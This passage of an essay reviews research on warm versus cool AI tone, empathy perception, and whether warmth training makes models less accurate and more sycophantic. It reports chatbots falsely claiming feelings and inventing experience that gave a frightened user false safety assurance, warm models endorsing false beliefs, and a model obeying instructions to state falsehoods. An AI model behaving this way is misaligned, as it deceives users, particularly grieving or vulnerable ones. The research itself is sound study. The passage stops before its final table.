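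When people think an AI wrote a message, they discount its expressions of feeling most consistently and its expressions of understanding least. Expressions of caring fall somewhere in between, and the studies disagree about them. This suggests that "After eleven years with her, of course you keep going back over it," which shows an understanding of Tilly's owner, should hold up better than "My heart is breaking too" when the reader knows a machine wrote it. Nobody seems to have tested individual sentences this way.

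Like onlookers, people who receive sympathetic replies often rate an AI's above a human's, but *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that they still tend to pick a human when they can choose who responds. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry, notes that this preference persists even when people have to wait for the human. They evidently want something from sympathy that ratings of the text don't measure.

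### Users who already know

Someone who opens ChatGPT doesn't need a label to know they are talking to an AI, and has presumably decided it is worth a try. How they judge its sympathy is a separate question, and the best evidence is what users have told researchers.

In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026), 100 employees of a large US technology company talked to a chatbot about something stressful at work. The chatbot asked 11 questions meant to help them see the situation differently, and acknowledged their answers. The researchers did not ask what people thought of AI, but some commented on it anyway. One found "the whole mimicking empathy" annoying, another said the chatbot was trying too hard, and a third did not trust software that cannot feel emotions. But one employee called a message "kind"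 while knowing it was automated, and another could tell it was a bot but still felt it was trying to be understanding.

All the employees knew the chatbot was a machine, so the annoyed ones had not noticed a deception that the others missed. They disagreed about whether kind words are worth anything when they don't come from a person. The study can't show how common either reaction is, because it reports only remarks that people happened to make. It also dealt with difficult colleagues and presentations, so its findings may not apply to conversations about death.

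*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least weekly. The participants kept diaries, gave interviews and shared 75 chats. Many described the experience as a kind of illusion they knowingly took part in. One compared it to role play, and another spoke of suspending belief. Some thought that remembering that the AI has no feelings helped them decide how far to trust it.

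The chatbots did little to remind them. In chats from eight participants, the chatbot claimed to be present or to have feelings, with lines such as "I'm so damn proud of you" and "I feel this in my bones." Users can discount these lines easily enough, but a claim in another chat was more dangerous. One participant had cut off an abusive relative who knew their address, and feared the relative would come. The chatbot replied that it had seen many people in the same situation, and that their abusers had found none of them. It had followed no such cases, so its false claim about itself also gave the participant false evidence about their safety.

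A machine can benefit from low expectations. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 people. AI support was more likely than human support to exceed people's expectations of empathy, which made it seem more effective. People were also less afraid that an AI would think badly of them. The participants' troubles were small, such as a rude remark, and the researchers don't claim that the results extend to serious ones. But Ruth, who went home to sleep on the night her father died, might find it easier to admit her guilt to something that cannot think less of her. If so, an assistant that convinced her it had feelings could lose some of that advantage.

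### The Vanderbilt message

In February 2023, a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. A few days later, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its own students about the shooting and urged them to look after one another. A line at the bottom credited ChatGPT. Students were angry, and an associate dean apologised the next day. One student told the campus newspaper, the *Vanderbilt Hustler*, that there was a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about togetherness.

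It is not obvious what was wrong with the email. The college disclosed that it had used ChatGPT, and this disclosure caused the trouble. Using someone else's words can't be the whole problem, because university leaders often sign letters their staff drafted, and people send printed condolence cards without offending anyone. The email was also rather general, but so are many official messages that students delete without complaint.

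A better explanation is that students had taken the email as a sign that somebody at the college had stopped to think about the dead and about them. Someone who buys a card has at least chosen it, but the credit to ChatGPT suggested that nobody had done even that much. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* makes a similar point about sympathy in general: people value it partly because the giver has to spend time, attention and emotional energy on it, which a chatbot doesn't.

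Experiments give this some support. In the study of medical advice, labelling the advice as the joint work of a human and an AI lowered perceived empathy as much as crediting the AI alone. Rubin and colleagues also found that participants who believed a human had replied to them thought the reply less empathic the more they suspected AI help. Zhao's replication found an effect in the same direction, but it was too weak to be reliable.

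If effort was the issue, the Vanderbilt case is less relevant to assistants than it seems. Ruth knows that no person will write the reply to her question, so its sympathy doesn't mislead her about anyone's effort. A hospice that had an assistant write its letter to her would be in Vanderbilt's position. She would assume the letter came from the people who had looked after her father, and might feel cheated to learn that none of them had written it.

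### Doctors and kind lies

Patients don't usually know what a doctor feels either. A cancer specialist may say "I'm sorry" several times a day and can't be equally moved each time, but few patients would call this dishonest. The doctor is at least capable of being sorry, though, and has chosen to say so.

Bad news can make a doctor seem less caring even when the doctor expresses just as much sympathy. *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion After a More Optimistic vs a Less Optimistic Message* (Tanco et al., 2015), a trial, showed 100 patients with advanced cancer two short videos in random order. In each, a doctor talked to a patient about treatment. Both doctors made the same number of sympathetic statements, but one gave a more hopeful message. Patients rated the doctors' compassion from 0 to 50, with lower scores meaning more compassion. The median was 15 for the more hopeful message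 and 23 for the less hopeful one. Patients who saw more compassion also tended to trust the medical profession more, but this correlation doesn't show that hope created the trust.

The patients were watching somebody else's consultation, and they tended to favour whichever doctor they saw second. The hopeful doctor also wasn't lying. Still, the trial suggests that sympathetic wording can't fully make up for an unwelcome answer. Tilly's owner might well find the accurate warm reply less caring than the falsely reassuring one, because the accurate reply includes the sentence about starting treatment a year earlier.

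People can think well of someone who lies to them kindly. For *Are Liars Ethical?* (2014), Levine and Schweitzer had participants judge people who had lied or told the truth in games played for money. Participants thought it more moral to tell a lie that helped another player than a truth that hurt one. *Prosocial Lies* (2015), by the same researchers, separated two kinds of trust. Kind lies increased trust in the liar's good intentions, which participants showed by risking more money on the liar, but reduced trust in the liar's integrity. Tilly's owner might likewise be glad to confide in a falsely reassuring assistant but unwilling to rely on what it says about the other dog.

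That assumes the owner finds out. Participants in these games knew that the other player had lied, but someone who believes a comforting falsehood has no reason to trust its source less. The liar in the games also sometimes gave up money to help, which made the kindness easy to see, while an assistant gives up nothing. Comfort that would seem tactful from a friend can also seem like a sales tactic from an assistant. Half of the participants in *Generative Confidants* worried that AI tells users what they want to hear, and one thought companies made it comforting to avoid losing customers.

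Levine (2022), in *Community Standards of Deception*, found that people consider a lie more acceptable when the truth would hurt someone without helping them. Earlier treatment would probably have given Tilly more time. That is the fact that hurts her owner most, but it is also the reason to test the owner's other dog, aged nine. If Tilly had been the only dog, a friend might be forgiven, by Levine's standard, for saying that nothing could have been done. An assistant seldom knows enough about someone's life to be sure that a painful fact is useless to them.

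### Courtesy or pretence?

The first argument for a cool tone is that it is more honest. When a person says "I'm so sorry," the words usually convey a feeling. An assistant may have no feelings, and its developers can't show that it does. By leaving the words out, it avoids making a claim that could be false.

Knowing that an assistant is a machine may also offer users little protection. One participant in *Generative Confidants* described talking every other day to something with no face, body or real emotions, and coming to think of it as perhaps a best friend. In chats from half the participants, the chatbot repeatedly reminded them that it was available. When a friend offers sympathy, it implies that you can turn to them again later. Some psychologists call a chatbot's version "thin" empathy, and the kind people give each other "thick". On this view, a warm reply is misleading even if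 the user understands how language models work, because it encourages them to respond as if somebody cared.

The opposing view is that warm wording is good manners. Kant argued in his *Anthropology* (1798) that polite shows of affection deceive nobody, because everyone knows not to take them literally. People don't read "Dear Sir" as a sign of affection, and passengers don't think a recorded apology for a late train expresses real regret. An assistant's sympathy is formulaic enough to count as a convention. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* found that a single template, with moves such as validating a feeling and paraphrasing what the person said, fitted between 83% and 90% of the replies from six models. Replies by people were more varied.

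Some evidence suggests that readers treat an AI's words of sympathy as a convention. In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, people who believed an AI had written the advice still gave it 3.08 out of 5 for seeming to share the friend's feelings. People attribute almost no feeling to AI, so these participants were probably rating how sympathetic the words sounded rather than whether the AI felt anything.

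But in most experiments, readers rate sympathy lower when they learn that a machine wrote it, so they evidently expect a little more than manners from a person. A defender of warm wording could reply that the lower ratings show readers correctly adjusting their judgment once they know the source. I find this persuasive for users who know what they are talking to, but it fails for someone like the confused user in Branch and Covaci's example, who mistook a chatbot for their daughter.

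Flat wording can mislead too. Several participants in *Generative Confidants* thought AI was objective or unbiased, apparently because it isn't human. A cool tone might strengthen that impression without making the answer any more impartial. In Sun's experiment, when an assistant had a neutral manner, shifting its opinion towards the user's increased trust in it. A cool assistant that tells Ruth it feels nothing is also making a claim about its inner life, although most people would find that easier to believe than a claim of sympathy.

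Much of the disagreement goes away if we look at particular sentences instead of general tone. "Eleven years is a long time to have had her" is about Tilly and her owner, and is true whatever the assistant feels. "I'm so sorry about Tilly" is close to a courtesy, and most adults will take it as one. "I lost a dog last year too" is a lie that no convention excuses. An assistant could sound warm without telling such lies. But if Tilly's owner asks whether it is really sorry, a polite formula is not enough, and the assistant should say plainly that it is an AI and does not grieve as a person would.

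## Does training an assistant to be warm make it less accurate?

In most experiments so far, training an assistant to be warm has made it less accurate, though researchers disagree about how much of the loss comes from the warmth and how much from retraining a model at all. The reply about Tilly shows that a message can be both warm and accurate. But an assistant has to manage this in every conversation, and training that changes its tone can also change the content of its answers.

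The main evidence comes from a University of Oxford paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of the truth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to write more warmly, and all five then gave more wrong answers.

### Making a model warmer

The researchers started with a public collection of about 100,000 conversations donated by ChatGPT users. They sorted these by type, such as factual questions, creative writing and advice, and drew equally from each type so that the models wouldn't learn to be warm about only one sort of request. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. They then had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style.

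An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the instructions given to GPT-4o. The model had to keep all the facts, add little length and write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", which included offering reassurance, validating feelings, using casual language and saying "we". The warm reply about Tilly is much less warm than that and sounds more like a kind vet than a best friend.

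Next, the researchers fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, so the models learned to imitate the warmer replies. The five were GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama (8b and 70b), Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

The researchers measured warmth with a score called SocioT Warmth. GPT-2, an old, small language model, estimates how probable a text would be after a phrase such as "My friend said" and after a phrase such as "The stranger said". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, so it is higher for text that sounds more like a friend. Scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested each model after its second pass.

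The score is crude. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, compared it with people's ratings of pairs of replies and found that it favoured the more empathetic reply only 31% of the time, which is worse than chance. But Ibrahim and colleagues also asked people, who found the retrained models' replies warmer than the originals', so the training evidently did make the models warmer.

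### What the warm models got wrong

All the test questions had checkable answers and came from four sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medical exam questions) and a set about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The researchers used 500 questions from each of the first three sets and 125 from the last. They reworded the medical questions as if a worried relative were asking, so "a 15-year-old boy" might become "my brother, a 15-year-old". GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its marks with people's.

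The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. After warmth training, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. Allowing for differences between tests and models, the average increase was 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than any of these averages, presumably because it describes particular models and conditions.

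The researchers also added a sentence or two to the questions to imitate what people disclose to chatbots. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals on the same questions.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| How much was at stake | 7.4 |
| Any emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.9 |
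| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Suppose 1,000 sad users each ask one such question, and the original model gets 200 wrong. The warm model would get about 119 more wrong. If the users hadn't mentioned being sad, it would have made only about 74 more errors than the original. Expressing anger or happiness made no reliable difference.

The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to agree when users stated a false belief. In *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) give the example of a user who thinks Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that Hitler had killed himself in Berlin. The warm model began, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together," then cited declassified documents to support the idea.

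Other mistakes could be fatal. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in a summary with the same title as the paper, gives the example of asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might answer that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

### Is warmth to blame?

Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad multiple-choice exam and on maths problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the exam. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 points to 6.99.

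The most important check was to train models to be cold. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the warmth from the rewritten replies, leaving them direct, concise and emotionally neutral, much like a cool tone. They then trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on these versions. Depending on the model and the kind of question, the cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points below the originals' to 3 points above. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

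The cold models were trained on the same old ChatGPT conversations as the warm ones and mostly kept their accuracy, which suggests that warmth, rather than retraining on those conversations, made the warm models less accurate. Mistakes that GPT-4o introduced while adding warmth are also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers made the cold replies from the warm ones. Many of those mistakes would probably have remained in the cold replies and made the cold models less accurate too.

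The comparison between warm and cold training still has gaps. The cold replies were more concise as well as less sympathetic, and the concision may have helped accuracy. For GPT-4o, the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for cold training than for warm, so each step changed the model less and was less likely to damage it. They also didn't train cold versions of the two smallest models, Llama-8b and Mistral-Small.

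In the last check, the researchers instructed three of the original models to be warm instead of retraining them. Accuracy tended to fall again, but by less and not for every model or test. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when users stated a false belief. This evidence is weaker, but damage from retraining can't explain the drops.

### The case for blaming the retraining

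Shi and colleagues think that Ibrahim and colleagues also needed to train a model on the original replies, with their tone unchanged. The cold models are not a neutral comparison, because retraining might have made all the models worse while practice in being direct made the cold ones better, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

Shi and colleagues did so with three models of about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using nearly ten times as many conversations from the same public collection. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the three tests that allow the closest comparison with the Oxford results.

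| Test | Model | Before training | After training on unchanged replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| | Qwen | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| | DeepSeek | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| | Qwen | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| | DeepSeek | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| MedQA | Llama | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| | Qwen | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| | DeepSeek | 68 | 58 | 59 |

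The average loss over the nine rows is about 6 points with either kind of reply, so warmth made almost no difference to these models' factual accuracy beyond the effect of retraining itself. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the training data, which are back-and-forth conversations between users and ChatGPT, and the tests, which are mostly single questions of fact or reasoning. The donated replies also came from an old version of ChatGPT, so a newer model trained to imitate them may pick up some of their mistakes.

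This is a serious objection, but it doesn't overturn the Oxford result. Retraining seems to damage small models more easily, as Llama-8b's exam score suggests, and the cold models that kept their accuracy were all larger. Shi and colleagues also trained on far more conversations, which gave the retraining more chances to do harm. Neither team has trained a large model on unchanged replies, the one test that would show how much of the 7.43 points is due to warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues do establish that a model trained to be warm makes more mistakes than the same model trained to be cold.

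Telling a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, also had mixed effects in the newer study. The instructions from the Oxford experiment reduced GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%. They lowered Llama's score on a medical reasoning test from 43% to 22%, but raised its score on maths problems from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long instructions led it to set out its working.

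### Two explanations

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth and mistakes might go together. First, models learn from text written by people, who often soften hard truths or tell white lies to spare someone's feelings. A model that learns to sound like a close friend may learn to do the same. Second, developers train models on people's ratings of their replies. If raters reward warmth even when a reply is wrong, the model learns to prioritize getting on with the user over correcting them. Warmth training would then strengthen a tendency the model already had.

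Either explanation would fit the results for sadness, since people are especially reluctant to contradict someone who is upset. Researchers could try to distinguish the two explanations by giving the same warmth training to a model that had never learned from ratings. If that model became just as inaccurate, the ratings could not be the main cause.

Sadness in a question seems to do little harm to the accuracy of a model that hasn't been trained to be warm. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) found that adding emotional wording to questions changed accuracy by less than 2% for every emotion tested. Shi and colleagues, however, found that emotional wording usually made models' medical reasoning worse, though it also made them slightly less sycophantic. The original Llama, which had no added warmth training, saw its score fall from 43%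 to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis services instead of answering. A distraught daughter who asks such a model what a drug did to her father could get a helpline number and no answer.

### From trivia to a death

The Oxford tests differed from conversations about grief. To simulate sad users, the researchers added sentences such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" to questions, without mentioning a death. Ibrahim and colleagues chose questions with clear answers so they could count errors. They also found early signs that warm models agree with users too readily about personal problems, where it is harder to judge whether an answer is right. All five models date from 2024, and companies now use more elaborate training than the single method the researchers tested.

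In the experiment, agreeing with the user's false beliefs about Hitler or the shape of the Earth was the pleasant thing to do, but mourners often hold false beliefs that hurt them. Suppose Ruth, whose father died in a hospice after she had gone home to sleep, writes, "I think he was suffocating, and I left him to it." A sycophantic model might agree with her, which would be cruel and probably wrong. A model that had learned to comfort people might contradict her, and might go too far by promising that he felt nothing at all. The Oxford results can't show which would happen, because none of the false beliefs in the tests involved users blaming themselves.

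The danger is simpler for Tilly's owner. A sycophantic model would be likely to confirm the belief "I think nothing could have helped her" because it is comforting, even though it is probably false.

### The models of 2026

Newer models are still sycophantic, and making them less so can make them colder. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with a simulated user who pressed for a particular answer over five messages. A reply counted as sycophantic if, for example, the model gave way without new evidence or offered unearned praise. Another AI scored the replies, and its scores agreed with people's about as well as people's scores agreed with each other.

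Under ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the conversations designed to elicit sycophancy. About 94% of the lapses came after the first reply. The Oxford tests used single questions, so they would have missed these later lapses.

Pulipaka and colleagues then told the models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell sharply in all eight, for example from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini. But the models more often ignored or misdescribed what users had said about their feelings and circumstances. In the conversations designed to test this, failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini. The cool reply about Tilly might count as a failure by this standard, because it never mentions her owner's distress.

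Developers also run similar tests, and have had reason to since OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which it defines as excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

Progress hasn't been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often obeyed standing instructions to say things it knew were false, if the falsehood seemed to do little harm. A company that wanted its assistant to reassure bereaved pet owners might well write such an instruction.

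### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

Several attempts to make models both warm and accurate have partly succeeded. In the simplest, Pulipaka and colleagues instructed models to keep their position under pressure while also acknowledging what the user had disclosed. Across four models, this instruction cut sycophancy by roughly half or more, and at most 2 of 110 conversations failed the test of acknowledging the user. The instruction to put accuracy first still produced 5 to 18 points less sycophancy. The researchers had adjusted the balanced instruction to suit their scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

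Choosing better training examples also helps. Shi and colleagues built two versions of a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. Every reply was warm in one version, while in the other the tone was direct for maths and logic, firm when a user pressed a wrong opinion, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

Even when every reply was warm, scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA changed by no more than 3 points for any model. Training on similar questions may have hidden some of the harm, but the result shows that warmth training doesn't have to cause a large loss of factual accuracy.

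Training a model to be warm throughout can leave its knowledge intact but make it less likely to stick to what it believes when someone pushes it to say otherwise. On a test of this, scores fell after the training from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. The versions trained to vary their tone scored higher, at 42%, 51% and 62% respectively, but they nearly always sounded less empathetic than the versions trained to be warm throughout.

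Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, changed training conversations so that the users were more blunt and sceptical and the replies stayed warm without giving in. Models trained this way remained warm and were less likely to help with harmful requests than models given ordinary warmth training. The experiment tested safety, not factual accuracy, and the models' general knowledge declined slightly. But it supports a suggestion by Ibrahim and colleagues that models should learn from examples of warm disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

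Developers could also reward a model for warmth and accuracy together. Ibrahim and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both recommend this, but neither team has tried it. Shi and colleagues did reward a small model mainly for empathy. Its replies became more empathetic, but it recalled fewer facts and became less honest. That was a single training run, but the result is what we would expect if a model gets better at whatever earns the reward and worse at the rest.

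I think developers can largely avoid the trade-off, but they are likely to run into it unless they train and test for both warmth and accuracy. The worst results came from teaching a model to treat every user as a close friend, whatever the question, and an assistant can be kind to someone in mourning without doing that. The hardest cases will probably be when the truth itself hurts, because adding a sympathetic sentence to a correct answer may not be enough.

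## Does tone change how far people rely on the answer?

A warm model's mistakes do the most harm when users act on them. In the experiments so far, tone has changed what people think of an assistant more than what they decide after reading its advice. Tone seems to matter more over several weeks, when a friendly manner makes people somewhat more attached to the assistant, though the subject of the conversations may matter as much. None of these studies specifically recruited people in mourning.

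### Advice from something that thinks or feels

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw a choice labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their own. These choices actually came from earlier participants and were right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. People still switched in 58% of the cases where the advice contradicted them, and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

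Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. The average was 59 for capacities such as reasoning and memory, and 12 for feelings. Those who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took more of its advice, while those who credited it with more feeling took slightly less. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional machine to be volatile or biased.

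People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious were more likely to say that they trusted its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't follow it more often (−0.10). People who said they trusted its advice on this particular task did tend to follow it more (0.58). The researchers asked about trust at the end, though, so some people may have concluded that they trusted ChatGPT because they had just been agreeing with it.

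These are all correlations, and nobody varied ChatGPT's tone, so the results don't show that a warmer tone would make anyone less likely to follow advice. People who think a chatbot has feelings may differ from others in many ways. For instance, frequent users of companion apps attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice. Colombatto and colleagues expect that a capacity for emotion might matter more in advice on relationships or mental health. The question of whether Tilly's owner should have the other dog tested is fairly similar to the country questions, unlike Ruth's question about whether she let her father die alone.

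### Warm advice against neutral advice

Two experiments by the same three researchers did vary the tone. The larger one, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), was set in an invented city threatened by flooding. The 407 UK participants read that experts had assessed a new flood barrier and recommended setting money aside for its risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, questioned an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again.

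The assistant gave everyone the same arguments, in either a warm or a neutral tone. Half of the participants also got explanations tailored to their job, studies or hobbies. The neutral, untailored version lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring made the drop about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale. The version with both was about as persuasive as the neutral, untailored one.

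Tone made no detectable difference to the decision itself. With every version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. A shift of a few points in confidence may be too small to reverse many yes-or-no decisions, including one about a blood test.

Warmth in this experiment meant a greeting that praised the question, such as "Great question", and a set of emojis, not acknowledgment of a loss. Participants rated even the neutral assistant 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, so the experiment compared an effusive assistant with a mildly friendly one. The manipulations also changed the length and readability of the answers. Once the researchers accounted for these changes, warmth alone no longer had a reliable effect on persuasion.

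I would also be careful about applying the tailoring result to Ruth's message. Explaining flood risk to a keen gardener in terms of gardening adds nothing to the argument, whereas Ruth is asking about the details in her message.

The smaller experiment points in the other direction. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions, with an incentive of ten pence per question. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. It might wrongly name elephants, instead of bottlenose dolphins, as the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. The warm version rewrote the neutral answers with emojis, "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer of more help at the end.

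When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that participants agreed with it were roughly twice as high if it was warm (p = .030). The researchers conclude that warmth increases overreliance, in which people accept answers they should reject. But warmth raised agreement by almost as much when the chatbot was right (p = .057), and the effect across all answers was not statistically significant (p = .077). If warmth does increase agreement, it may do so whether the answer is right or wrong.

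The harm was also smaller than the extra agreement suggests. When the chatbot was wrong, people using the warm version did not get reliably fewer questions right than people using the neutral one. Each question had four options, so some people who rejected the neutral chatbot's answer presumably picked another wrong one.

Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two people consulted ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 never did. Tone made no detectable difference to this, but people who trusted chatbots more in general checked less. Tilly's owner may usually check answers but have no energy to in the week after a death, and the experiment could not show that.

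Neither experiment provides much evidence that a warm tone greatly affects whether people accept a single answer. This is only partly reassuring, because training a model to be warm can make it less accurate. If people accept a warm assistant's answers as readily as a neutral one's, they will accept more wrong answers.

### When people's trust and their behaviour differ

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) studied 360 people in the UK and the EU, who each spent three minutes with a chatbot called Alex that was raising money for an invented wildlife charity. There were eight versions of Alex, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. The rational versions used statistics and research, and the emotional ones used personal stories of grief or joy. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

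Compared with optimism, pessimism lowered trust in Alex by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37. Yet people donated slightly more to the pessimistic versions, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = .05). Rational reasoning raised perceived competence by 0.36 points but did not reliably change trust or donations. Donations also did not differ reliably across the eight versions.

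Even so, people who trusted Alex more gave more, by about €0.97 for each extra point of trust. This doesn't contradict the finding for pessimism. Generous people may tend to trust whoever is asking, and participants rated their trust after deciding on the donation, so some may have adjusted the rating to fit. Designers therefore can't conclude from this correlation that raising trust will change what people do.

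The versions of Alex differed in content as well as tone, and no real money changed hands. When the pessimistic versions used rational arguments, only 38% to 49% of people in a separate group identified the reasoning as rational. This is relevant to grief because grim statistics may sound emotional even when the wording is dry. If an assistant gives Ruth the survival rate for her father's cancer in one plain sentence, it might not seem cool to her.

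In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a real lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants found ChatGPT much more trustworthy than the human advisers (by 0.92 standard deviations) and its advice much more convincing. But average donations did not differ by a statistically significant amount. They were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

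One reason may be that the advice was similar. The amounts ChatGPT suggested averaged £36.70, and those suggested by human advisers averaged £35.90. When asked directly how it would split the money, the model gave everything to charity in all 20 trials, so in the conversations it had evidently moved towards what users wanted. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People may find an adviser convincing but not change their decision because the adviser recommended what they already planned to do.

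The experiment compared ChatGPT with people and did not vary tone, but it suggests a problem for studies of reassurance. Suppose Tilly's owner has already decided against more vets, and an assistant agrees. If the owner then skips the second dog's blood test, that would look like reliance on the assistant, although the owner might have skipped it without asking.

*Tailored to you* (2026) summarizes a study by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. These decisions have more personal consequences than one about an imaginary flood barrier, but the evidence is again self-reported.

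### A month of conversations

A mourner may consult an assistant many times, and the effects of its tone could build up or wear off. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The engaging voice was more expressive in both its intonation and what it said.

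People spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 4.35 with text. The two voices differed by only about 36 seconds a day, which doesn't suggest that people found the engaging one hard to stop using. After the researchers adjusted for minutes of use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. Emotional dependence meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it.

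These advantages shrank among heavier users. People who spent longer with the neutral voice socialised less and used the assistant more compulsively than comparable text users. The researchers compared each voice with text, so these results don't directly show whether the neutral voice, with its cooler tone, was worse than the engaging one.

The text chatbot also used warm language. An automated count found empathetic responses in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% of the engaging voice's and 29% of the neutral voice's. The engaging voice was therefore closer to text in empathy than the neutral voice was, yet it had the largest advantage over text on dependence. This suggests that warm words alone did not cause dependence. A voice may affect people for reasons unrelated to warmth. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper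 and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of 1,530 US adults, found that adding speech to text made a system seem more human and its answers seem more accurate, while having the system call itself "I" made no general difference.

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so loneliness could just as easily have led to longer conversations as resulted from them. Average loneliness fell slightly during the month, but every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused the drop.

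### When the assistant seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial on this question. The researchers adjusted a Llama model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking version expressed emotions and humour, claimed experiences of its own and showed a growing interest in the user, which goes well beyond the warm reply about Tilly. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either emotional and personal matters or British politics.

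The table shows how much average scores differed between the relationship-seeking versions and the colder ones, and between emotional and political conversations. All differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

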